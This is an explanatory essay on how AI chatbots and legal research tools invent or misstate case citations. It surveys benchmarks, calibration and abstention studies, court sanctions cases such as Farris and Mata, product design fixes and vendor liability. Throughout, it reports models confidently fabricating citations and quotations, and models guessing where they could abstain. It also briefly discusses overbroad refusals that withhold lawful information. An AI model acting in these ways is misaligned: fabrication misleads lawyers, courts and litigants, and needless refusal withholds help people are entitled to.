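No published test appears to measure how often GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models invent American case citations, with or without search. The closest evidence concerns Thai statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from decided Thai cases and checked whether each section of law the models cited exists.

| Model, answering from memory | Sections that do not exist |
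|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% each |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

The leading models did remarkably well, but statutes are an easier test than cases. A legal code numbers its sections in order, so a model that guesses section 400 of a code with 1,000 sections has named a real section. For a case citation, a guessed volume and page will rarely match the start of a decision, let alone one with the right name.

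A cited section can also be real but irrelevant. When the 13 proprietary models in the test could search the law, 39% to 64% of the sections they cited were not ones the court had relied on. Many came from the same statute and may have been harmless extras, but the existence check can't distinguish those from wrong answers.

With search, all 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections. One of them, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, had invented 11.1% of the sections it cited from memory. OpenThai 2.0 Legal had the same search tool but never used it, and invented 19.4% of the sections it cited. A product can therefore offer search and still give the user citations from memory.

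Search has not always worked this well. Rao and colleagues tested ten older models and agents with web search and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by these systems had probably never existed. Two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so how a developer connects the search results to the final text probably matters more than the number of searches.

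*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models released in 2026 still fabricated the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic detail right in only 31.8%. They often gave the correct journal, year and first author but invented the coauthors. The request for complete details may have encouraged this, but a legal citation requires them too. The results for Thai statutes and medical articles differ so much that neither rate is a safe estimate for American cases.

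### Five ways to signal doubt

Even when the error rate is low, the user still has to find the occasional false citation. A model or product can help by indicating doubt.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I believe there is a case on this, but I may be wrong." | The words may not match how often the model is right |
| Stated percentage | "I am 70% sure of this citation." | The model generates the number as text, the same way it generates the citation |
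| Internal probabilities | The probability the model computed for each token | Users normally can't see them, and they reflect word choice as well as facts |
| Abstention | "I can't identify a case for this point." | The model may withhold correct citations too |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | It is the same for every answer |

To test a stated percentage, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

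*calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)*

Suppose a model generates 80 citations with a stated confidence of 95%, of which 76 are real, and another 20 with a stated confidence of 60%, of which eight are real. Confidence matches accuracy in the first group but exceeds it by 20 percentage points in the second, where only 40% of the citations are real. Weighted by group size, the calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

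To be useful, a model's confidence must be well calibrated and also lower for false citations than for true ones. If GPT-5.1 put "93% certain" next to every citation, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about 93% of them were real in the test by Liu and colleagues, but a lawyer would not know which ones to check. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates false items from true ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false item gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

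### Why an invented case looks as certain as a real one

A person who half remembers a case might say "something like *Varghese*, from around 2019". A legal citation has a fixed format that doesn't allow this vagueness, so a model that follows the format fills in every part.

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about its uncertainty, but the finished text doesn't show it. The model may give nearly all the probability to one name when the case is famous and spread it over dozens of plausible names when it is inventing a case, but the user sees a single name either way. Even in an invented name, later tokens are often highly probable. Once the model has written "China Southern Air", "lines" is almost certain to follow. A low probability also doesn't necessarily indicate doubt about the facts, because there may be several good ways to write the same sentence.

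Invented case names can closely resemble real ones. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained on legal reasoning, lists among the model's output *Bowers v. Hardy*, a name similar to the well-known Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. All 12 case names that the researchers extracted in one check passed their test of correct form, which does not show whether the cases exist.

Better signals may come from the model's internal activity. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes small programs, called probes, that read this activity as the model writes and flag names, dates and citations that it is probably inventing. In tests on long answers, the probes were far more accurate than methods based on the model's uncertainty about its words. The method works on models with up to 70 billion weights and takes little compute, so a product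 could in principle mark each doubtful citation as it appears. But only someone with access to the model's internals can install a probe, so a law firm using ChatGPT or Claude would depend on the developer to provide one.

### Models that guess and models that decline

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested how often models decline to cite a case, which avoids inventing one. They wrote research questions based on 1,000 American court opinions and asked 21 models, without search, to name the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. On the questions they answered badly, 20 of the models still named specific cases more than 94% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 89% of the time.

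These percentages show how seldom the models declined to answer, but they don't measure how often the models invented cases. A real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it, and the instructions told the models to list cases directly.

Chen and colleagues then told three smaller models, "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." The share of poor answers that named a case fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. None got noticeably better at naming the right authorities. Such an instruction may prevent some invented citations, but a lawyer can't rely on it.

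Current models differ widely in their willingness to guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) asks difficult factual questions in six areas, including law, and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it got about 22% wrong, which is about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that last figure is 11%, and its score of 54 implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

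Fable 5.1 thus gave more correct answers but also made over four times as many errors. A lawyer looking for ideas might prefer Fable, while one who won't check the answers would be safer with Gemini. A tendency to guess matters most for obscure cases and does little harm where the model has learned the material well, as Fable's perfect record on Thai statutes shows.

A model's error rate can look misleadingly low if it often declines to answer. In the biomedical study, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of fabricated responses, apparently 10.2%, but it answered only about half the requests, so about one in five of the references it did give was fabricated. A user who sees a model decline often may assume the references it does give are real.

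Models can also refuse too broadly. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a blanket refusal or generic disclaimer withholds information that the user needs and the law clearly supports. In their example about the deadline to appeal, a good answer would give the 60-day rule and say when it applies. Likewise, a model without a reliable citation can still explain the legal issue and suggest search terms.

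### Demir's test of missing authority

Demir studied what models do when the right authority is not among the options. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from American court opinions. Judges often summarize a case's holding in brackets when they cite it. Each question leaves out one of these summaries, and the model has to pick it out from five similar ones.

Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 questions and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer. In one example, the passage cited *In re Bernal* about a remedy that a court was unwilling to create. All six generative models chose a holding from a different case about late claims.

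The study compared these models with four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026. Its developer, TypeSafe, trains it to give probabilities that match how often it is right.

| Model | Type | Correct on the original questions | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
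| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
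| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show the difference that matters most to a lawyer. Jev and GPT-6 Luna scored almost the same on the original questions, but when none of the holdings was right, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding more than twice as often as Jev did. However, Jev also rejected about a quarter of the questions that did have a right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash arguably struck the best balance, choosing a wrong holding only slightly more often than Jev and rejecting far fewer answerable questions.

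The generative models were small or cheap, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings. Stronger models with more time to reason might do better, though Demir cites earlier research in which training for reasoning sometimes made abstention worse. The test also had models choose among real holdings, which is different from inventing a case. The right answer was missing in 31% of the questions, which may be far more often than in practice.

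Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence on 1,000 of the questions. When no holding was right, it chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Ignoring answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but a user would need a set of questions with known answers to discover that 90% was the right cutoff.

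The decision models' probabilities were more informative, with AUROC scores between 0.73 and 0.89. A user can choose how much doubt to tolerate by adjusting the probability cutoff. These probabilities can still mislead. Demir cites another study in which Jev's confidence sometimes stayed high when the question contained no relevant information.

### Combining two models

Comparing two models' answers can also reduce wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider chose the same one, wrong holdings fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

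Per 100 questions, that means nine fewer wrong citations and about ten more unnecessary lookups. The trade is worthwhile if one wrong citation is worse than about 1.1 unnecessary lookups, and a lawyer facing a $3,000 fine would surely think it is. The total number of lookups is somewhat larger, because Demir's count leaves out those that correctly reveal a missing authority.

Demir assumed that a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary lookup. Under that assumption, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half the questions to a person to check and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

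Demir then used Jev's probabilities to train Qwen3-8B, a small model that a firm could run on its own computer without sending client documents to anyone. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose "none" for most questions, and its calibration error was 0.504. After 90 minutes of training on 10,000 questions, its calibration error was 0.025 and its accuracy was 63.8%, almost the same as Jev's 63.9% on the altered test. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 74.9%, but that version chose a wrong holding more often (38.1% against 31.2%). Training on Jev's probabilities made the small model similarly cautious without human-labelled answers, but it presumably passed on Jev's mistakes too.

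### How people respond to expressed doubt

A good signal prevents errors only if people act on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how messages about risk affect people who use language models for health information. The messages lowered trust in the models on every scale, but participants who saw them were just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers as those who saw none. They may have accepted that AI is fallible in general without doubting their own particular decisions, much as a lawyer might know that chatbots invent cases and still trust a particular citation.

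Showing uncertainty in more detail can make users rely on the AI more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual words, for the relations between things in an answer, and for the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty display instead of checking for themselves. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer reduced people's confidence in their final answers.

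*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on how citations affect trust. The experiments found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. An invented case can therefore make the surrounding argument more convincing.

None of these experiments tested lawyers preparing a court filing. People may take more care when they could lose their licence over a mistake, although the sanctions cases show that some lawyers do not.

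### Would a warning on each citation have helped?

Court decisions rarely record what warnings appeared on the filer's screen, so we don't know how many sanctioned users ignored one. At least one of them, Feldman, certainly knew the risk from another source, because an opponent sent him a list of fake cases before he filed more. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants are often unaware that AI can invent cases. These litigants would probably learn the most from a specific warning.

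It is harder to tell whether a warning would have stopped Schwartz. He believed ChatGPT was a search engine, and a note beside *Varghese* saying that the model had not looked it up would have corrected that belief before he filed. But he kept quiet even after his own search for the case failed, and that failure was stronger evidence that the case was fake than any such note.

Whether a signal reduces errors overall depends on how many users were already checking their citations. Suppose it flags 60% of false citations, and everyone responds by checking only the flagged ones. People who would have checked nothing now catch 60% of the errors, while those who would have checked everything miss 40%. The signal therefore helps overall if fewer than 60% of users were checking all their citations before, and does harm if more than 60% were. A product could reduce that risk by labelling unflagged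 citations "not checked" instead of leaving them unmarked, since users can mistake a missing flag for approval.

The signal would also have to stay with the text. In *Lacey*, a flag on Copeland's screen would have disappeared when he typed his notes into an outline and emailed it to the other firm. In *Lexos*, the local lawyer read the whole brief and saw nothing suspicious in any citation. A "not verified" label after *Hockett v. City of Topeka* might have made him look up the case, but only if Seth had left the label in the draft.

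## Designing legal AI products, and what vendors answer for

Users can delete a warning label, but a product can also keep some false citations out of the draft. How many it keeps out depends largely on whether the model generates each citation or the software copies it from a record.

### One question through three products

The sample citation, *In re Deepwater Horizon*, concerns whether a company may appeal on behalf of its officers. The Fifth Circuit said it may only if their interests coincide and something genuinely prevents the officers from appealing on their own. The wrong answers below are invented to show where each kind of product can fail.

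A chatbot without search generates both the legal rule and the citation from its weights, without comparing either with a document. It may reproduce *Deepwater Horizon* correctly or produce the nonexistent *In re Gulf Shrimp Processors*.

A chatbot with web search turns the question into search terms, reads a few web pages and writes from them. It may find a law firm's article that gives only half of the legal test, and then present that half as the court's whole test. It may find the free copy of the opinion, which lacks the printed page numbers, and guess which page to cite. It may also add a second case from memory, and that case may be made up.

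A legal research tool searches a database of opinions. Many such tools convert the question and every stored passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. The model then receives the passages closest to the question. Its answer can still be wrong in several ways, even when the cited case is real and the link works. The search may return the wrong case, such as one about companies paying their officers' legal bills, because the wording is similar. The model may find the right case but report the losing argument as the ruling. Or it may add a claim the source doesn't support, such as that every federal circuit follows the same rule, and put a link to *Deepwater Horizon* after it.

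In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by Judge Brinkema, but attributed it to Judge Ellis. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

### The test of "hallucination-free" research tools

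The study examined vendors' claims that their products avoid hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, wrote that its product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from Westlaw, which it owns.

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and into Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research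 in May. They also gave GPT-4 the same questions, without search.

They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without sources counted as incomplete. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, regraded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the grades.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
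|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it seldom gave a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not case law.

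Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI kept its current error rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, roughly 31% of its complete answers would be false. Length therefore explains less than half of the gap between the two tools.

In most of the published examples, the tools misdescribed real authorities, so these figures don't measure how often they invent cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to *Robers v. United States* when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It also generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri camping law as in force and cited the decision that had struck it down. The tools also sometimes invented law. Westlaw's tool, for example, quoted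 a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

By comparing the answers with the documents that each tool displayed, the researchers identified likely causes. An answer could have more than one.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, law or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
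| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often retrieved the right text but misread it. These are informed guesses, because the researchers could not see which passages the models had received.

They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations, leaving out cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, filtering out bad citations also removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

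### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported a company spokesperson's objection that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching case law and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations that was about the untested product. Both objections were fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

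Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study used types of questions that customers rarely ask. The researchers acknowledge that they chose hard questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use, so both figures could be right. Even at 90% accuracy, a lawyer who asks ten questions for a brief has about a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer, if the errors are independent.

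LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the company's lead over its rival and said that a newer version had addressed many of the problems. It described the company's promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The answer about the Missouri camping law meets that definition because its link leads to a real case, but few lawyers would read the advertisement that way.

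Writing for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people should weigh the harm from errors against the benefits of the answers. Dahn also recommended calling them "errors" because "hallucination" often means only fabrication. "Errors" would be the better word, since a lawyer who hears that a product doesn't hallucinate may stop checking whether it describes cases correctly.

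### Later tests

None of the later tests discussed here repeats the 2024 test on current versions of the same products. *From Process to Evidence* describes each study of legal AI as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing the law of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis's got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, and Lexis's missed 71% of the laws it should have found.

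STARA, a research system that some of the same authors had helped build, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, so the model has the necessary context. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers found that the official answers, compiled by federal lawyers, had left out some laws. They made those corrections only for STARA, so the commercial tools' correct scores may also be somewhat higher. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

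Other products did better on broader research questions. In a test by the company Vals AI, three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT each scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy on 210 questions, while lawyers working without AI averaged 71%. The legal tools scored higher than ChatGPT on source quality, 76% to 70%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that CoCounsel took part in an earlier Vals test of other legal tasks, but Lexis+ AI withdrew. Buyers therefore have the least independent evidence about some of the most widely used products.

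Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight retrieval systems and tested them on European privacy law and Luxembourg's civil code. With a simple keyword search, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its privacy answers and 8% of its civil code answers. With a search based on embeddings, those rates rose to 36% and 22%. For a small Llama model, however, embeddings lowered the rate on the civil code from 46% to 32%. Because the better search method can depend on the model, a vendor has to test the two together.

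The 20% figure is high partly because GPT-5's privacy answers with keyword search averaged about 18 separate claims. Only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported.

### The same failures in court

In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit first suspected AI use because the principal brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". John Farris was appealing the lengthening of his sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours.

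The judges questioned three passages in the brief. Every authority cited in them was real, but all three quotations were false. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did overturn an increase, but over how to count the people involved. The brief quoted that decision as finding no evidence that Anthony had supervised anyone, although he had admitted being a supervisor.

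Howe conceded that AI had produced the false quotations. Because he edited the draft, the opinion does not show exactly what CoCounsel wrote, and one brief is too little evidence to estimate how often the product makes such errors. The case does show that a drafting tool can put false quotations in a brief even when the company behind it has an enormous case database. Comparing the three quotations with their sources would have taken Howe six minutes, at two minutes each.

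Demir cites a second case, *Mercante v. Tarzia*. In October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The admission does not show what the tool got wrong.

A specialist tool can also fail to catch fabricated citations. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a Texas lawyer said he had run a brief with invented cases through Lexis's AI, which did not flag them, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*.

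Lawyers who read the cited cases notice these errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools often cite cases that do not support their answers. For example, an answer might state that Missouri courts are split on temporary insanity and cite a case that does not support that statement.

### Six design changes

The table considers how six changes would have affected two well-documented incidents, assuming that ChatGPT in *Mata* and CoCounsel in *Farris* had included them.

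| Change | *Mata*: invented cases | *Farris*: false quotations | *Farris*: misstated holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only from a database | Stops them | No effect | No effect |
| Link each citation to the opinion | Reveals that there is no opinion | Helps a reader who clicks and compares | Helps a reader who clicks and reads |
| Match quotations automatically | Flags the quotations from them | Flags all three | No effect |
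| Mark unchecked citations in exported text | Warns the next reader | Warns the next reader | Warns the next reader |
| Block export until the user opens each source | Stops them | Helps if the user compares | Helps if the user reads |
| Separate research from drafting | Stops them if the user must select real cases first | Makes them less likely | Makes them less likely |

Citing only from a database is most reliable when the model never writes the citation itself. The model selects a record, and the software prints the name, volume, page, court and year from it. This design stops invented cases and case-name mismatches, and it can also stop wrong page references if the stored text includes page numbers. It would have caught *Hockett v. City of Topeka* in *Lexos* and *Booth v. Allstate* in *Lacey*. But the tool can't cite anything outside its collection, and a complete collection is expensive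 to build. Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because its collection was too narrow.

Even good legal databases need safeguards against fake cases. After Judge Castel attached the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his *Mata* ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both published it with working links, some of which led to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library. They soon replaced the text with an image. Both now try to avoid linking false citations, although some have still linked to the real case at the same volume and page.

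Links to sources save time for people who want to check citations. LexisNexis already provides them and advises users to review any citation that lacks one. A vendor with its own database can add links at little cost, but people without a subscription may be unable to open them. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the link worked, but the title and authors beside it were wrong. A link that opens at the exact passage would help more than one that opens on the first page. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even then, the reader has to ask whether the source has authority in the relevant court, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case.

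Of the six, quotation matching probably offers the most benefit for the effort. A plain text search takes little computing and would have flagged the false quotations in *Fletcher*, *Lacey*, *Lexos* and *Fivehouse*. Better still, the software could copy the passage directly from the source so that the model never retypes it. Even then, a model could paraphrase the same false statement without quotation marks, or attribute genuine words to the wrong speaker. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized users' "full intellectual property protection" for what they made in an online game. Those words are in the opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant.

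A mark in the exported text would help when drafts pass between people, as in *Lacey*, unless somebody retypes the text. *Farris* is discouraging, because Howe filed the brief with the file name still intact. But a mark beside each false quotation would have been harder to overlook than the file name during six hours of editing. The main drawback for the vendor is that the draft looks unfinished, which may lose a sale to a competitor with cleaner output.

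Blocking export until the user has opened every cited case is the only change that forces somebody to act. An invented case would stop the export because there would be no opinion to open. At two minutes per case, opening 20 would take 40 minutes, and many users would click through without reading. They could also copy the text by hand or switch to a chatbot without the block. Self-represented litigants would need free access to the opinions, or the block would shut them out. A law firm could impose the block on its own staff more easily than a vendor could on its customers.

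Separating research from drafting means the user first finds and selects the authorities, and the drafting tool may cite only those. In *Lexos*, Seth would have seen that he had no cases if a tool had required him to choose them before drafting. The separation would also give users a natural time to read the cases they select. But they would lose the instant, fully cited draft, which may be what attracts many customers, and a model could still misdescribe a selected case.

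A vendor could therefore prevent four of the five kinds of error mostly by having software copy text instead of having the model generate it. In the earlier example of a brief with 20 authorities, this would save much of the 80 minutes spent listing authorities, looking them up and checking quotations, but not the four hours spent reading to confirm what each case held.

In late 2026, Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* invited lawyers to "cite with confidence" using "Fiduciary-Grade AI" built on Westlaw and Practical Law content. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. A buyer should ask which checks the product performs and how often it describes cases incorrectly.

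### Who pays now

Courts penalize the person who signs the filing. In *Farris*, the judges wrote that lawyers' duties "apply no matter the tools attorneys use", including tools from trusted legal companies, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning. Howe lost his fee and faces possible discipline, but the opinion does not penalize Thomson Reuters. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

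Self-represented litigants can also owe large sums. A Missouri appeals court ordered one to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented case law, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026).

Vendors tell users to check the output of their AI tools. Thomson Reuters stated on the home page of AI-Assisted Research that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should use it alongside other research. Terms of use for AI services also commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy. These warnings inform or bind customers, but an opponent who spends hours looking for a fake case has not agreed to them.

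Magesh and colleagues point out that professional guidance in New York and California tells lawyers to understand the risks of their tools. They note that in 2024 no legal AI company had published the error rates lawyers would need to do so.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. The complaint concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and signed away the right to reopen it. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not go back on the agreement. According to Nippon, she uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself.

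Nippon alleges that ChatGPT wrote more than 60 filings for Dela Torre in two lawsuits, and that they included one fabricated citation (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). The company claims that OpenAI practised law without a licence, interfered with the settlement, and helped Dela Torre abuse the court process.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" and argues that a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent required for the claims of interference and aiding abuse. Nippon answers that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because the company monitors conversations. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026.

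Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a mere word predictor. But a tool can be useful without intending anything, so the two positions are compatible. Nippon's stronger point is that people at OpenAI chose how to train and sell the product, though it will be difficult to show that they intended to disrupt this particular settlement.

The licensing claim has a different weakness. Illinois has a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI well, but Nippon relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, thinks ChatGPT did practise law because OpenAI had built no mechanism to make it refuse. The counterargument is that people have long used books of legal forms to represent themselves. The dispute is over whether advice about one person's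 own case goes further than a book does.

The ruling may have little bearing on false citations. Only one of the defects alleged in the 60-odd filings is a fabricated citation, and Nippon would have had to respond to the filings even if every citation had been correct. Nippon was also the user's opponent. A sanctioned lawyer who sued a vendor would have a harder case on one point, because the vendor could argue that the court had punished the lawyer for not checking the citations.

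### Should vendors be liable?

The economic argument for liability is that vendors can prevent many errors cheaply but don't pay for the harm those errors cause. Suppose a drafting tool produces 100,000 briefs a year, and 1% contain a false quotation that costs the opponent and the court $2,000 to sort out, for a total loss of $2 million. If quotation matching would prevent all of that loss for $500,000, the vendor ought to build it, but has little financial reason to while other people pay the $2 million. Vendors can also see errors across thousands of users, far more than any one lawyer sees.

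Reputation gives vendors some incentive to make their products accurate. That incentive would be stronger if buyers could compare products, but independent tests are rare and major vendors have stayed out of some of them. Vendors' marketing also strengthens the case for liability. A company that tells lawyers its citations are free of hallucinations encourages them to skip the check, and ordinary rules against misleading advertising could apply without a new AI law.

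The best argument against vendor liability is that the signer can usually catch an invented case in two minutes and knows the text is going to a court, which a general chatbot's developer often doesn't know. If vendors had to pay for every false citation, lawyers might check even less. Developers might also make their chatbots refuse legal questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, thinks AI on balance gives access to the legal system to people who would not otherwise have it.

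Holding vendors liable only for breaking specific promises or omitting inexpensive safeguards would avoid much of this harm. A vendor that advertises verified quotations should pay when its software never compared them with the source. Making a vendor pay is harder to justify when its tool linked to the right passage and warned that the description was unchecked, but a lawyer filed the description without reading the passage. A self-represented litigant who can't open the case or understand it has a better claim than that lawyer, particularly against a company that promotes its chatbot as a way for people without lawyers to get justice.

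## Training models to leave out a citation they are unsure of

Developers can also train the model itself to leave out a citation when it has little basis for one. But much of the training and testing of language models rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

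In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows consistent patterns, but it can only memorize a stranger's birthday, which follows none. The researchers prove, under simplified assumptions, that the error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of the birthdays wrong.

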